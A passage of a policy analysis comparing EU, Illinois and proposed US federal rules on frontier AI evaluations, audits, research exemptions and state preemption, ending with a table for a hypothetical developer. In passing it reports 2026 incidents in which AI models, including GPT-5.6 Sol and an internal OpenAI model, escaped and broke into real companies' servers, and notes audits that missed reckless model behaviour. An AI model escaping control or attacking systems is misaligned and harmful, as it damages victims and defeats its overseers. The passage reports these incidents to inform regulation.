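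The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. Ardley, which doesn't need an audit under either Illinois law or the July text, would have all four duties if it sold its model there. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

The European Union's AI Act lets a company do its own evaluations. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most leading developers signed in 2025, is stricter. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate each systemic-risk model unless it is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

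The exception for similar models saves pointless work when a developer releases a minor update. But it relies on the developer to judge whether two models are equally safe, and Anthropic's own audits missed how recklessly some of its models would behave. A new model could match the old one on every familiar test and still be more willing to attack a real company.

The exception for a shortage of evaluators is harder to defend. It applies when outside expertise is scarcest, which may well be when a model has a new and poorly understood ability. It also gives developers little reason to help the market for evaluators grow. The Code should instead require a developer that cannot find an evaluator before release to get an outside evaluation within a few months afterward.

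Companies objected that the Code's requirement for an outside evaluation of the model went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that developers shouldn't "grade their own homework". The Code does not require an audit of the company.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Corran, the maximum would be about $60 million, or 60 times the Illinois penalty for a first violation. The Commission's powers are closer to the emergency order in the July text than to the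 MONITOR Act, because a company can launch a model without permission but may have to withdraw it later.

### Does the research exemption cover testing?

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the 2026 break-ins outside the Commission's authority, since they happened while companies were training and testing models. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company didn't intend to release.

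The case for the exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it's hard to see how it could protect later tests of the same model.

The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition doesn't fit an accidental escape very well, even one that reaches a real company's servers and has real consequences.

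Despite the exemption, the Commission's guidelines treat the duties for systemic-risk models as covering the model's whole life, starting with the main training run. This is reasonable because a developer can't assess a model's risks before release without testing it, and a duty to protect the weights would be nearly useless if it began only at launch. The most sensible reading is that the exemption leaves researchers free to experiment but doesn't excuse a developer from securing a model it plans to sell.

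On that reading, the rules would still not cover a model that is never released outside the company. This is a serious gap, and the July text is better here because it explicitly covers internal use. OpenAI could also point out that the break-in happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### What federal law would displace

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

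The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. It defined development to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It exempted general laws, such as those on fraud, and laws on what happens after deployment. The draft would almost certainly have blocked the Illinois audit, because that audit examines how a company decides whether to release a model.

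Bullock thinks courts would have applied the draft's ban to much more than the three frontier laws. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't let states do. By the same logic, the draft would have blocked a state law on selling models if companies could comply only by training them differently. It would probably have blocked Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and it might have blocked some states' child safety rules for chatbots. Bullock was even more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise have passed between 2027 and 2029, as models became more dangerous.

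The July text was narrower. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would displace state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leave states free to protect consumers and children. This is close to a trade Bullock had called reasonable, in which states give up their catastrophic-risk laws in exchange for equivalent federal ones.

Federal audits still wouldn't fully make up for the loss of the state laws. The retailer with one frontier model would no longer need an auditor. States also couldn't fill gaps in the federal bill, for example by requiring an adequacy assessment of Bexcombe. If preemption took effect as soon as the July text became law, the Illinois audits could stop up to a year before the federal ones began.

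Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's November update would not override stronger state laws. A court would then have to decide what "stronger" means. The Illinois law covers some companies that the July text leaves out, but its penalties are far lower, so neither is stronger in every respect. If the update is also stronger than the Illinois law in some respects and weaker in others, comparing the two one duty at a time would be much easier than comparing them as a whole.

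### One national rule or many?

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte as saying the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road". Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. A company that has to satisfy 50 versions of the same rule will spend a lot of time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

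So far, though, the three state laws differ little. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that they use the same template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A developer that complies with the Illinois law has done most of what the other two states require. The Illinois law also bars cities from adding their own rules.

Expertise is a better reason for a national rule. Commerce can write detailed regulations, draw on classified intelligence and license auditors, while Illinois has little experience with anything similar. Bullock also argues that the federal government needs to start building this capacity now, because it couldn't do so in a few weeks if AI suddenly became a much bigger threat.

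The main argument for state authority is that states can act when the federal government does not. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, as Capitol News Illinois reports. Illinois lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers can't easily ignore them. States can also try ideas that Congress may later copy. The yearly audit in the July text closely resembles the one in Illinois, which would not have been available as a model if Congress had blocked state laws in 2025.

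A federal law could also fail after it passed if officials never used their powers. Under the July text, states couldn't replace the missing audits, which is a bigger risk than some duplicated paperwork.

Illinois has already written a good compromise. The Act requires the state's emergency management agency to identify federal rules that are at least roughly equivalent to the state's own, including on audits. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, so it would have only one set of duties. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates Illinois law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty even if Commerce did nothing.

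The weakness is that each state would decide for itself which federal rules were good enough. Congress could prevent this, and avoid duplicate audits, by declaring that a completed federal audit satisfies any state's requirement for the same kind of audit. Any company that didn't get a federal audit on time would again be subject to the state requirement, so federal inaction wouldn't eliminate the audits altogether.

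### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose Congress passed the July text without its preemption clause, and Corran released a new model in the United States and Europe on 1 March 2029. Corran has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the model is too different from earlier ones to qualify for the exception.

| Stage | Illinois | European Union | July text | Could the work be shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
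| Tests before release | Corran's own | Corran's own, plus outside evaluators | Corran's own; the IVO may also run tests | Yes |
| Report on the new model | Public report | Report to the Commission's AI Office | Public report | Mostly |
| Risks from internal use | Summary, normally every three months | Disputed before release | Summary, normally every three months | Yes, between Illinois and Commerce |
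| Compliance audit | Yearly | None | Yearly | Yes, almost completely |
| Adequacy assessment | None | None by an outside auditor | IVO report at least every six months | Only as evidence for the others |
| Serious incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 72 hours | The facts, but not the decision to report |

The two compliance audits are the easiest to combine because their requirements are similar. One auditor could do the work once and write two reports, adding a short section for any duty that only one law imposes.

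Corran's IVO could carry out the EU's outside evaluation if it met the Code's standards for independence. It would already know the model well, and its hacking or biology tests would be equally informative to EU and US officials. The evaluators would also need to cover European concerns, such as manipulation, that the July text leaves out.

Sharing audits would save less money than complaints about a patchwork of laws suggest. If a second compliance audit cost $1 million, skipping it would save Corran about 0.03 percent of its yearly AI spending. Saving auditors' time matters more, because few people can do this work, and an auditor who is repeating the same interviews for Illinois isn't examining another company.

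Corran might still prefer separate audits, because a frank report written for one government could become evidence for another. It could give Illinois a redacted report, but the Commission could demand the full version of any document it needed to check compliance. Corran would therefore have a reason to ask its auditor to put less in writing. Regulators who want shared audits should agree in advance on who can see the full report and how they may use it.
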